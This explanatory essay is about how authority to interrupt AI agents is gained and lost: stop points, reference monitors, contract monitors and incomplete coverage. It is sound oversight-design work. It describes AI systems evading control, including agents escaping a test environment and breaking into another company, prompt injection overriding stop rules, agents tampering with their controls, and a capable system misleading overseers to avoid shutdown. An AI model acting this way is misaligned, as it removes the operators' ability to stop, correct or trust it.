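# Authority to interrupt AI systems: what it requires and how it is lost

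## What authority to interrupt an AI system consists of

Authority to interrupt an AI system is the ability to make the system stop by deciding that it should. The holder, or *controller*, may be a person, an organisation or an automatic safeguard. *Interruption* means any deliberate halt of a running system, from a short pause to full shutdown. The subject draws on computer security, law and the economics of organisations. It has become pressing now that AI systems act as well as write, for example by paying invoices, deleting files, sending email and passing work to other systems.

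Someone can stop a chatbot on one computer by closing the program. A *distributed AI system*, whose activity runs across several agents, machines, services or organisations, is harder to stop because the order has to take effect in all of them. *The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), recounts how agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 got out of their test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing whose it was, but could act only on its own machines. OpenAI had the right to shut the agents down, but did not know they were attacking anyone until it traced the attack to them four days later.

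### The parts of a distributed system

The example used throughout is an invented manufacturer that buys its parts through an AI purchasing system. An *agent* is a model together with the program that carries out the model's outputs through tools, such as a browser or a payment service. An *orchestrator* is a program that starts agents, assigns them work and collects their results. The manufacturer's orchestrator runs 40 worker agents, 25 on one cloud provider's machines and 15 on another's. Each worker places about six orders an hour, so the system places about 240 an hour, or four a minute. A queue holds tasks for later, such as reordering bolts on Thursday or chasing a late shipment at nine tomorrow. The system has two *credentials*, which are keys that let a program use an account, one for the company's payment account and one for its email. The workers delegate the search for some parts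 to a supplier's agent, which runs on the supplier's machines.

A language model takes in text and emits text, so none of the models in this system can itself pay anybody. When a worker "pays" an invoice, its model emits a request to pay, in a format that the surrounding program recognises. The program checks that the worker may use the payment tool, attaches the credential and sends the instruction to the bank, which moves the money. The program then feeds the bank's reply back to the model as text, and the cycle begins again.

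Perez argues that even output in which a model resists its own shutdown does nothing until a program executes it. A company can therefore halt the activity on the program's side, whatever the model outputs, by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection. This is right provided that the company knows which programs execute the outputs and the outputs cannot change those programs. A worker with permission to run any command on its own machine may be able to edit the software meant to restrain it.

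Perez also uses the singular "the program" for several things: the orchestrator, the connectors through which it calls tools, and the services those connectors reach. Each is a possible *stop point*, a place where a controller can halt activity. In the example, the stop points belong to at least five parties: the manufacturer, two cloud providers, the bank and the supplier.

### Grades of interruption

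Suppose the purchasing system starts ordering ten times too many bearings. The mildest response is to *throttle* it, say from six orders per worker per hour to one, which still lets 40 orders an hour through while people work out what is wrong. A *pause* freezes the workers and keeps their memory so that they can resume, but queued tasks may still start unless the pause also covers the queue. *Withdrawing permissions*, such as by revoking the payment credential, leaves the workers comparing offers and writing emails, and they may well promise to buy things they can no longer pay for. *Terminating* ends the processes and loses their unfinished work. None of these cancels orders already placed, so the company also has to *reverse effects* by cancelling orders, recovering payments and writing to the suppliers. Reversal is not strictly a halt, but the company will want it as much as the halt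 itself.

A stronger grade is not always safer. Perez points to chemical plants, where the running process keeps heat and pressure under control and an abrupt shutdown can cause the release that the operators feared, so they have to shut the plant down in a fixed order. Stopping a purchasing system is less dangerous, but killing it between a payment and the matching order still leaves a payment with no order.

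Authority to interrupt an AI system depends on a property researchers call *interruptibility*. In its fuller current sense, this means that human operators can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any moment, using means the agent cannot tamper with. An off switch only lets them stop the agent, and the agent might be able to disable it, it might work only between tasks, or using it might wreck the plant. Redirection is perhaps the most underrated of the other abilities, because a manager who can tell the workers to stop buying bearings but continue with everything else will intervene sooner than one who can only shut down purchasing for the whole factory.

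When the controls on an AI system are coarse, an order to restrict it can cut off more users than intended. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

### The right to stop and the power to stop

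*Formal authority* is the right, under law, contract or company rules, to order a stop to an AI system's activity. *Effective authority* is the power to make that activity stop in time by deciding that it should. Someone who has formal but not effective authority has *nominal authority*.

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, drew a closely related line inside firms, between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders formally control a board that top executives may in practice dominate, and those executives in turn often rubber-stamp what the divisions send up. Their explanation is information. In their model a boss and a subordinate both look into a set of possible projects. With probability E the boss learns what each project is worth, and she then picks her own favourite.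 If she learns nothing and the subordinate (with probability e) has done his homework, she approves his proposal, because choosing blind could be worse. Her expected payoff is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her favourite project, α is the fraction of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is what her attention costs her. The subordinate has real authority in a share (1 − E) × e of cases.

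Made-up numbers show how quickly a boss can lose control. Let e be 0.9 and α be 0.6. A boss who informs herself half the time (E = 0.5) decides 50% of cases and her subordinate decides 45%. If overload cuts E to 0.1, she decides 10% and he decides 81%, although her formal right is unchanged. Her payoff, before subtracting the effort of staying informed, falls only from 0.77B to about 0.59B, a loss of under a quarter, and she saves a great deal of that effort. Rubber-stamping can therefore be a sensible response to a heavy workload, which makes it hard to fix by urging people to be vigilant.

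The purchasing manager is in the position of the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. At 240 orders an hour, she has 15 seconds for each. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four design workshops in which domain experts worked at nearly that pace, with 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers. Participants often tried to check them one by one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The workshops did not set out to measure how many errors slip through, but the complaint is consistent with the model. Aghion and Tirole list further factors that shift real authority to subordinates, including urgent decisions and the need for several superiors to agree before anyone intervenes. Both factors apply to a purchasing system that runs on two clouds and answers to both finance and IT.

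Effective authority over an AI system requires both the information that Aghion and Tirole write about and orders that take effect. In their model, an informed boss always gets her way by overruling her subordinate. But a purchasing manager may know everything, order a stop, and find that 15 workers on the second cloud carry on.

Both gaps occur in practice. Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained, nobody stopped the system. Among the incidents where a stop had been possible, the legal or institutional right was mostly missing for informational, economic and societal harms, such as deepfakes and biased risk scores, while the technical means were mostly missing for physical harms and agentic systems. The 80% figure may be too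 high, because a system that its operator quietly switched off in time may never reach a database of harms. The contrast between the two groups seems more reliable, and it suggests that giving more people the right to stop agents will do little by itself.

### What the person at the stop needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions that a person overseeing an AI system must meet for the oversight to reduce risk.

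- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace where everyone ignores what the overseer does. Time can destroy this power too, if the chance to override lasts a split second.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
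- **Self-control.** The person can settle on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that no normal mind stays on it.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests their due. A manager whose bonus depends on purchasing volume is a doubtful candidate.

All four come in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. On this account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so someone with nominal authority but no power to stop a system is not morally responsible for failing to stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight puts people in this position by assigning them responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so, which creates an illusion of control.

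An escalator accident shows that a working stop button and the right to press it are not enough to get a machine stopped promptly. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Boston-area station and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Any of them was allowed to press the marked stop button beside him, and the button worked, but nobody pressed it until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person that July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are not proof, but the most likely difference between them is what people knew and were ready to do.

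A person's position is also a poor guide to their authority to interrupt an AI system. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human *gate*, whose contribution the process needs to produce any output, from a human *switch*, who can correct a process that otherwise runs by itself. If the purchasing manager must approve every order above €10,000, she is a gate for those orders, while her power to halt the workers makes her a switch. Baum and Laux point out that a gate who clicks "approve" without looking oversees nothing, and a good switch may protect people better. The two also fail differently. If the manager falls asleep, large orders wait for her approval, but the workers keep placing small ones.

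Sterz and colleagues describe four conditions that an individual must meet. In a distributed system, an organization may meet all four without any one person doing so. For example, a finance officer may see the problem while an engineer she has never met is able to cut the connection. Perez therefore looks at the arrangement around the person, along four dimensions. *Technical affordances* are the forms of interruption that the technology allows, at which points, how fast and with what damage. *Interruption authority* is the legal or institutional power to order a stop, and the process for contesting one. *Epistemic triggers* are the evidence that justifies a stop. *Epistemic standing* concerns whose knowledge counts, and is the least familiar dimension and the easiest to overlook. The first person to notice the surplus bearings will probably be a warehouse clerk who has no room for them,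 and the company loses that early warning if it gives her no way to raise the alarm.

For an escalator, the four answers are a button, anyone present, a visible hazard, and common sense. Perez finds that the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic AI system, but none can stop all of it. This is surely too broad a claim for a firm that runs everything on its own hardware, but it describes the purchasing system well. In the dispute over Mythos and Fable, the affordance existed because Anthropic could cut access. The parties disagreed about the other three: whether the decision belonged to the state or the company, what evidence of danger was sufficient, and who should have the last word on the models' safety.

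### A working definition

A conditional captures what effective authority amounts to:

*If the controller decides to stop the activity, the activity ends soon enough to matter, whatever the system does.*

The "if" must cover decisions that the controller could make but has not yet made. Otherwise, a controller who never decides anything would satisfy the condition trivially. "Whatever the system does" means whatever it can do with its present abilities and permissions, since no stop would work against a system that could do literally anything. Authority is therefore relative to the system, and a more capable model or one additional permission can end it even if the stop itself is unchanged.

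Seven conditions follow from asking how the sentence could turn out false, or true and useless.

| Condition | The words it comes from | How it can fail in the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| No route around the stop | "the activity ends" | Workers buy on account in a supplier's web shop, so revoking the payment credential changes nothing |
| Coverage | "the activity", meaning all of it | The stop reaches 25 workers and misses the other 15, the queue and the supplier's agent |
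| Timeliness | "soon enough to matter" | The stop takes half an hour, and the workers place 120 more orders |
| Knowledge | "decides", "soon enough to matter" | Nobody notices the bearings until the invoices arrive |
| No successful resistance | "whatever the system does" | An agent with administrator rights restores what the controller has switched off |
| A holder able to act | "the controller decides" | The one person with the right to order a stop is on a long flight |
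| Persistence | "if", on any day the system runs | An upgrade gives the workers new credentials, and the stop procedure still revokes the old ones |

The top two rows are easy to confuse. A route around the stop is a path to a consequential effect that avoids the stop point. Engineers call the absence of such paths *non-bypassability*, and computer security has long used the term *reference monitor* for a checkpoint with this property. Coverage is the share of running, delegated and scheduled activity that the stop reaches. A company can close every route around the stop for its own workers and still fail to stop the supplier's agent from buying on the company's behalf.

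Knowledge differs from the other components because a controller without it could still have a working stop and satisfy the conditional. It is needed because "soon enough to matter" is measured from the start of the harm, not from the controller's decision. An hour spent not noticing the harm affects 240 orders, as many as an hour spent waiting for the stop to work. A controller also needs some idea of what is running to decide what to stop.

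All seven conditions must hold at once, so modest weaknesses add up. If each had a 95% chance of holding on the day of an emergency, and they were independent, the chance of all seven holding would be 0.95 to the seventh power, or about 70%. Real failures are hardly independent, so the true figure could be anywhere from 65%, if no two failures ever coincide, to 95%, if they always do.

Under company rules, the purchasing manager may stop the system whenever she sees fit, but she holds no credentials, so her decision takes effect only through a platform engineer. Her authority can still be effective, since most authority works through other people; a judge does not carry out her own injunctions. Whether it is effective depends on how dependable the engineer is. At eleven in the morning, he reads her message and revokes the system's credentials within five minutes, after 20 more orders, so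 she has effective authority. At one in the morning, he is asleep and nobody covers for him, and the system places another 1,920 orders by nine. Her authority is therefore nominal for a good part of every day, although the rules stay the same.

The engineer holds every credential but has no right to use them to stop the workers. If he does so anyway, the workers halt, so he has effective authority without formal authority. But his superiors can order a restart ten minutes later, and he knows that he will have to justify himself. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after overriding a system may hold back even when they should act, and an engineer with no mandate risks more than having to file a report.

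A case that Perez cites suggests that authority to interrupt an AI system requires the right to stop it as well as the power. A stranger changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent did so, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. If authority were only the power to make the agent stop, the stranger would have had it. The owner had lost any means of restricting that power to people with a right to it. Similarly, if a purchasing system halts for anyone who asks, a competitor could use it to leave a factory short of bolts.

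## Non-bypassability and the routes around a stop

The first condition for effective authority is non-bypassability, meaning that there is no way around the stop. The idea comes from work on computers that the US Air Force wanted to share among people with different security clearances, and it applies to AI agents with little change.

### The reference monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered a user who is allowed to log in and write programs, and who writes them to attack the machine. Fences and guards don't help, because he is already inside. Anderson's remedy was the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can take the form of a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and privileges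 such as "read" and "write" in the cells. Anderson's sample table includes "stop" as a privilege.

An AI agent resembles this user even if it isn't malicious, because it has legitimate access and produces instructions that nobody has read in advance. A company that already runs a reference monitor over its agents has most of what it needs for a stop, since it can halt them by emptying their rows in the table.

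Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

- **It is always invoked.** If some programs may skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus, and they have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
- **It is tamper-proof.** A check that the checked program can alter is worth nothing.
- **It is small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyse and test it completely, because otherwise they have no grounds for believing that it meets the other two requirements.

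Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave the "always invoked" requirement its usual name, *complete mediation*, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized. Applied to interruption, this requirement becomes non-bypassability, and the second becomes *tamper resistance*, which means that the system under control cannot alter or disable the stop.

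A stop can easily meet one requirement and fail another, as four possible stops for the manufacturer's purchasing system show.

| Stop | What it gets right | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The bank freezes the payment account | No worker can unfreeze it | Workers can still buy on credit |
| Every order passes through one gateway, whose settings the workers can edit | Nothing goes around it | A worker can switch it back on |
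| A script of twenty lines shuts down the workers on one cloud | An engineer can check every line | It does nothing to the other cloud |
| Every order passes through a gateway that no worker can edit, with 4,000 rules added over six years | Nothing goes around it and no worker can alter it, as far as anyone knows | Nobody can say what it will let through |

Repairing one fault may also introduce another. Anderson's example was the Honeywell HIS 635 computer, running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But a program had to ask the operating system to read or print anything, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the checkpoint could answer that objection, but the checkpoint would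 then contain between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The system was also vulnerable to tampering, since several teams had already broken in.

A company that treats its orchestrator as the stop has the same problem. If the orchestrator can place orders without going through the gateway, the gateway is not always invoked. If the company claims that the orchestrator is trustworthy, it has to verify all of it, including any language model that helps run it.

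Anderson also doubted that testing could substitute for verification. The Air Force knew of "tiger teams" that tried to break into systems to expose their flaws. All the known attempts had succeeded, but he pointed out that even a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown. Similarly, a team's failure to find a route around a stop does not show that no route exists.

He was more hopeful about systems with a narrow purpose than about computers on which users could run any program. A computer that only answered queries could be reasonably secure even with 1972 technology, provided users had no other facilities and nobody had planted a hidden entrance during construction. A similar distinction applies to agents. An engineer can list in an afternoon the routes a purchasing worker with a fixed set of tools has to the outside world, while a worker that can run any command on its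 machine can use every route the machine has.

The reference monitor does not itself ensure that the system reliably identifies its users, that someone protects the machines and the lines between them, or that the hardware works. Anderson assumed these conditions, and a stop needs them too. The stranger who shut down an agent by copying its owner's display name exploited the lack of a reliable check on who was giving the order, without bypassing any checkpoint.

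### The routes as a graph

Non-bypassability is easier to check on a diagram that has a point for every agent, tool, service and consequential effect, and an arrow from one point to another wherever the first can act on or through the second. A route is a chain of arrows from an agent to an effect. A set of stop points is a *cut* if every route passes through at least one of them. A stop is non-bypassable if the points the controller can close form a cut.

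In the purchasing system, a stop must prevent payments and binding orders. Each of the 40 workers can send a payment through the payment gateway, email an order to a supplier through the email gateway, or hand a job to the supplier's agent through the delegation channel. That makes 120 routes, and the manufacturer cuts them all by closing the three channels. Closing two would not be enough, because each channel works without the others. Karl Menger's 1927 theorem gives the general rule that the smallest number of closures needed to cut every route equals the largest number of routes that share no closable point. Each independent channel that a company adds for its agents is therefore one more channel to close in an emergency.

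Suppose the manufacturer instead has the larger cloud provider shut down its 25 workers. The 15 workers on the other cloud can still pay, so they keep placing 90 orders an hour. Shutting down only the workers on the smaller cloud would leave 25 workers placing 150 orders an hour. Shutting down both groups is a cut and takes only two closures, but it depends on prompt help from two other companies, destroys unfinished work, and lasts only until something starts new workers elsewhere.

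The best cut therefore depends less on the number of closures than on what the company is likely to have overlooked. A cut close to the effects, such as closing the three gateways, also holds back agents that nobody knew were running, since they too need a gateway to buy anything. Shutting down both clouds, a cut close to the agents, also prevents effects that nobody had thought of, such as a worker cancelling the factory's insurance. A company unsure of both its list of agents and its list of effects has reason to build both cuts.

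Either cut is reliable only if the drawing shows every channel the workers could use. Suppose somebody gives one worker a browser with a saved login for a supplier's web shop, where the company buys on account. All three gateways still close, but they no longer form a cut, because the login has opened a fourth channel. The drawing needs to include that channel even if no worker has ever used the shop, because the arrows stand for what the workers could do. A record of what they have done may leave some arrows out.

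Closing the delegation channel prevents new jobs from reaching the supplier's agent, but the agent can finish the jobs it has already accepted without further contact. If the workers delegate one order in ten, or 24 an hour, and each takes the agent two hours, about 48 jobs are in progress at any time, and all three closures together stop none of them. The manufacturer could stop them only with the supplier's help, for example through a contractual right to cancel and a working way to use it.

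The same drawing can show tamper resistance. The payment gateway reopening is itself an effect, and any chain of arrows from a worker to that effect is a way to undo the stop, so the company needs to cut those routes too. If that second cut depends on a password, a worker obtaining the password becomes the next effect to prevent. The series of cuts has to end in something the workers have no means of operating, such as a key that an engineer keeps in a drawer.

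### Why an instruction to the model is not a stop point

The easiest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop. This often works, and unlike cutting a connection, it lets a cooperative agent finish a step such as matching a payment to its order before it halts. But the agent still has its tools, credentials and network connections after it receives the instruction, so every route around the stop remains open, and whether the agent uses one depends on what the model produces next.

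In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared agents with operating systems and concluded that rules written in a prompt meet none of Anderson's requirements. In the purchasing system, such a rule is not always invoked, because software that shortens a long conversation to fit the model's memory may drop it. It is not tamper-proof, because the model receives the manager's instructions and a supplier's email as one stream of text, and words in the email can override the rule. Nobody can verify it, because that would require predicting the model's output for every text it might read.

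The comparison also shows that little else may prevent an agent from getting around a stop. Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks and looked for their counterparts in agents, mostly coding assistants. Eleven had a full equivalent and 65 had none, and most of those 65 were protections. Developers had added the functions within about three years, assuming that the model would cooperate, whereas operating systems have protections because their designers assumed that a program might be hostile.

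If each of the 40 workers has an independent 99% chance of obeying an instruction to stop, the chance that all of them stop is 0.99 to the fortieth power, or about 67%. Workers that run the same model and read the same instruction will tend to obey or fail together, so the real chance is probably higher, but more workers will keep running when a stop fails. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) observe in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that training makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it.

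The instruction is still useful. The manager can send it first, give the workers half a minute to finish what they are doing, and then close the gateways whether or not they have replied.

### Cutting agents off from their model

Cutting the link between a worker's program and the model can also stop the worker. In most commercial agents, the model runs on its provider's servers, so if the link goes down, the program has nothing new to execute.

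The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued interim advice on AI agents in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems had taken unauthorised actions. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the agency wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately, and warns that this may take more than stopping the AI process. Organisations should also be able to quickly restrict the agents' network access and interrupt their communications with the infrastructure that runs the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* adds that the NCSC advises keeping three things separate where possible: the machines on which agents act, their supporting infrastructure, and the services that run the model. If everything runs on one machine, the controller may have no connection to cut and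 may have to shut down the whole machine.

If all 40 purchasing workers use one model from one provider, the manufacturer can cut off their access to it with a single closure. Every earlier cut in the drawing needs more closures, but this one leaves some activity running. Each worker may already hold an output that it has not yet executed. At one order per output, the workers could place up to 40 more orders, as many as the system normally places in ten minutes. An ordinary program that a worker started earlier, such as one that reorders bolts whenever stock runs low, keeps running because it needs no model. The supplier's agent also keeps running because it has its own model. This is presumably why the NCSC pairs the measure with restrictions on network access, which close the routes out of the worker's program.

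Two other parts of the advice help make a cut possible. One is to deny network connections by default and permit only those on a list. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this in 1975 as basing access on permission rather than exclusion. If an engineer forgets about a route the workers should not have, such as the one to the web shop, it stays closed, whereas under a rule of exclusion it would stay open.

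The other is to keep credentials away from the agents. A go-between program can attach the payment key to each request as it passes, so that the worker never receives the key. This matters a good deal for the three-gateway cut, because a worker that holds the payment key may be able to bypass the gateway and send instructions to the bank from anywhere. If the key exists only inside the gateway, every payment has to go through it.

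The NCSC also says that agents may discover weaknesses in the controls around them. It recommends several layers of isolation, with regular checks of how these are set up, and tells organisations not to rely on prompting alone. Formal guidance will replace this provisional advice.

### What the proofs about agents assume

Researchers have recently begun to prove theorems about checkpoints for AI agents. These theorems hold for any agent, including one that an attacker has taken over.

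In *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems*, David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) studied agents that companies use to find weaknesses in their own websites by attacking them. Such an agent must be able to attack the agreed targets without harming anything else. A *contract* lists the permitted targets, the allowed and forbidden kinds of action, a budget, and who may receive the findings. Before each action, a monitor checks it against the contract and everything the agent has done so far.

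In their example, the agent may only read pages on one client's websites, and may make at most 10,000 requests. It makes six requests, and the monitor blocks three: one that follows a redirect to a site outside the contract, one that tries to submit data, and one that would send the findings to an outsider, prompted by hidden instructions on a web page. The monitor doesn't need to detect those instructions to block the last request, because the outsider is not on the list of allowed destinations.

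The proof rests on two facts. An empty record of actions breaks no contract, and the monitor adds an action to the record only if the action is admissible given what is already there. The record therefore never contains a breach, however long it grows and whatever the agent intends. This reasoning assumes nothing about the model, so the result holds for every model. It also covers stops, because a monitor can stop the agent by switching to the strictest possible contract, which allows no actions.

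The guarantee depends on the record being complete. David and colleagues' *Effect Observability Assumption* is that every real effect of the relevant kinds corresponds to an event that the monitor detects beforehand, and that an action cannot go ahead once the monitor has refused it. They say explicitly that a tool that bypasses the monitor voids the guarantee. The monitor's position also matters. A monitor deep in the operating system can detect that a worker is contacting a website, but encryption hides whether the worker is reading a page or submitting a form, so the monitor cannot enforce a rule about forms. The theorem also does not cover information hidden in the timing or content of permitted actions, or mistakes in the contract itself. The researchers had a computer check the main proofs, which is good reason to trust the logic but does not show whether a particular company has found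 all its tools.

Ciliberto and colleagues ask more of the agent, which must submit a mathematical proof with each request showing that the action respects the contract. A program called the *Airlock* checks the proof before acting. They illustrate this with a travel agency's agent that books a family's trip. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the designated consulate. When it receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, it tries to do so, but the Airlock blocks the request because no valid proof exists. If the job is unfinished after thirty days, the Airlock automatically ends the contract and refunds the family's deposit.

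This division of labour is a clever way to meet Anderson's third requirement. Because checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, the untrusted agent does the hard work and the trusted part can stay small. But the design relies on the familiar assumptions that the agent's only channel to the world is the tools in the contract and that the descriptions of those tools match what they do. If the booking tool can charge a fee that its description omits, the Airlock will accept a valid proof based on an amount that leaves out the fee.

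*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026), a proposal from a Chinese security company, defines the *execution boundary* as the last checkpoint at which a proposed action can still be denied before it has any outside effect. Each approved action receives a single-use permit. To interrupt an action, somebody may cancel its permit just as an agent uses it. In 100 trials of this race, each permit ended in one of its valid final states, such as used or cancelled. That matters to a manager who stops the system and needs to know which orders went out. The trials ran on a minimal implementation with one kind of financial transfer, so they show that the rules can work but provide little evidence about how they would perform in a busy company. Wu and colleagues do not claim to establish complete mediation or non-bypassability, which they leave to whoever deploys the system.

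All three works therefore conclude that if every effect has to pass a checkpoint, the agent's intelligence and intentions don't matter for the effects the checkpoint governs. Whether every effect does have to pass it depends on cables, accounts and contracts with suppliers, so a proof about the checkpoint can't settle the question. The manufacturer may well strengthen its authority to interrupt more by spending an afternoon looking for forgotten logins than by getting a better monitor.

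### A legal requirement of exclusive control

US law requires a checkpoint of this kind in stockbroking and specifies who must control it. Stockbrokers with direct access to an exchange may let customers trade through that access, and some once let customers' computers send orders to the exchange in the broker's name without checking them first. A faulty trading program could then run up losses for which the broker was liable before the broker had seen any of the orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission ended this practice with Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, adopted in 2010. Brokers must have controls that block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits or look erroneous, and these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control".

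The rule's requirements are similar to Anderson's. Orders must pass the broker's controls before they reach the exchange, and "exclusive" means the customer whose program is trading cannot loosen those controls. For verification, the rule relies on regular reviews and a yearly certification by the broker's chief executive, which is much weaker than the complete analysis Anderson wanted.

By the same standard, the manufacturer would have direct control over its payment gateway if it could close the gateway without asking a cloud provider, and exclusive control if neither the orchestrator nor the supplier could reopen it. Many arrangements that look sound would not give exclusive control, because the engineers who build an AI system often give the orchestrator broad administrative rights for convenience.

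A stop that can't be bypassed is easier to build for stock trading than for purchasing. An order reaches an exchange only through one of the exchange's members, so a point where every order can be stopped exists before anyone designs a control, and the regulator only has to say who operates it. A company can buy bolts by card, email or telephone, in a web shop, or through another company's agent, so it has to create its own bottleneck and then persuade its staff not to open convenient ways around it.

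### Whether any stop holds against a far more capable system

The problem so far has been that companies overlook routes around a stop. A more radical objection is that no amount of care would be enough against a sufficiently capable AI system. In *Control Inversion* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that controlling a superintelligent system would be an adversarial contest against something faster and more strategic than the people in charge, and that they should expect to lose the contest, whatever constraints they started with.

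Applied to stop points, the argument has four premises:

1. A system is useful only if it has channels to the world that are wide enough to do serious harm.
2. People are among those channels, since they read what the system writes and act on it, and a controller cannot close a person like a gateway.
3. Designers will miss some of the channels.
4. A far more capable system will find an open channel, or talk somebody into opening one, before the controller can prevent it.

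It follows that no stop is non-bypassable against such a system. The third premise has the most evidence. Every tiger team that Anderson knew of got in, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents left a test environment that was supposed to contain them. Greater capability bears on the fourth premise, and an invented example shows how much it could matter. Suppose that a system has 30 possible channels and that its designers have a 98% chance of dealing with each one correctly. The chance that at least one stays open is then 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Ordinary purchasing workers aren't looking for an open channel and might happen to use one in one emergency out of a hundred, so the stop fails about 0.5% of the time. The same stop, with the same flaws, fails about 45% of the time against a system that searches thoroughly.

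One reply is to give the system fewer options. In his essay series *How Do We Solve the Alignment Problem?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats the danger as depending on both an AI system's motivations and its options, so limiting its options can provide safety even when its motivations are in doubt. This reply denies the first premise, because much useful work needs only narrow channels. The purchasing workers could do most of their job if they could only choose from approved suppliers, below a price limit, through one gateway. With 3 channels instead of 30, each still with a 98% chance of being closed, the chance that at least one is open falls from 45% to about 6%.

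The weakness of this reply is that it makes the system less useful, and the loss grows with the system's abilities. A company that pays for a system able to negotiate contracts and redesign its supply chain will not want to confine it to a list of approved bolts. Carlsmith himself expects limits on options to become harder to rely on as systems become more capable. Denying connections by default also helps against the third premise, because it usually closes channels that the designers forgot. But it works only for channels that run through configurable equipment, which excludes conversation with the staff.

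Another reply is that a person can cut the electricity to a computer without out-thinking whatever runs on it. A program that beats every human at chess stops when someone pulls the plug, because skill at chess has no effect on the supply of current. This denies the fourth premise, or at least its assumption that a contest over a stop is always a contest of intelligence. The reply is sound for the machines that lose power, but it fails if the system's activity continues somewhere else. It also assumes that a person has already decided to cut the power, and a capable system might prevent that decision by seeming harmless or by persuading the person to wait.

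The hardest route to close is through the people who can stop the system, because it could mislead them. A building manager who can cut the power to the server room but never reads the system's output is hard to persuade, but he also doesn't know when to act. He has to rely on the purchasing manager, who reads the purchasing workers' messages every day and could be misled by them. A better arrangement is to let several people stop the system independently and to require agreement before anyone restarts it. The system would then have to mislead all of them to keep running. If it had an 80% chance of misleading each of five people, and their judgements were independent, it would succeed about 33% of the time. Their judgements would not be fully independent if all five relied on the same reports, so at least one of them should have a source of information that the system does not write.

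The argument does refute any claim that a stop will hold against every possible system. But effective authority only requires a stop that works on the particular system in question. For workers with three narrow channels and no administrative rights, the first premise is false, and the company has a good chance of building a real cut. For a highly capable system that can run any program, use the open internet and talk freely to the staff, all four premises are plausible, and a company that deploys one should not assume that its stop will work.

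## Reaching every copy, delegate and scheduled task

If an engineer kills the worker that is ordering too many bearings, the orders may continue. The other 39 workers run the same model on the same instructions. The killed worker may have started *sub-agents*, which do parts of its job, and left tasks scheduled for Thursday in the queue. The supplier's agent still has the jobs it accepted earlier. The orchestrator, which keeps 40 workers running, starts a replacement within a minute.

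A stop that misses copies, delegates and scheduled tasks has poor coverage. The company can still prevent purchases by closing its gateways, but the agents keep running, and anything they prepare in the meantime may go out when the gateways reopen.

Coverage, measured in orders, depends heavily on what the engineer kills and in what sequence. If he kills only the 25 workers on one cloud, he covers 62.5% of the ordering. If he kills all 40 but leaves the orchestrator running, coverage is nearly complete for a minute and then close to zero. If he shuts down the orchestrator first and then the workers, the 48 or so jobs already with the supplier's agent still turn into orders over the next two hours. And if the queue is a separate service that starts its own worker when a task falls due, the order for bolts still goes out on Thursday, when everybody believes the system is off.

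Even a worker that receives the stop may finish what it was doing. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks, the ready-made software that developers use to build agents. The tests used small fixed programs in place of a language model, so the results depended only on the framework. Every framework had at least one configuration in which an action took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Five of the frameworks can also pause for a person's approval before an action, but in all five the pause held back only the branch that needed approval, while a parallel action in the same step went ahead. A purchasing worker could therefore email a supplier to confirm a €12,000 order while waiting for the manager to approve it, and the supplier would have the confirmation even if she rejected the order.

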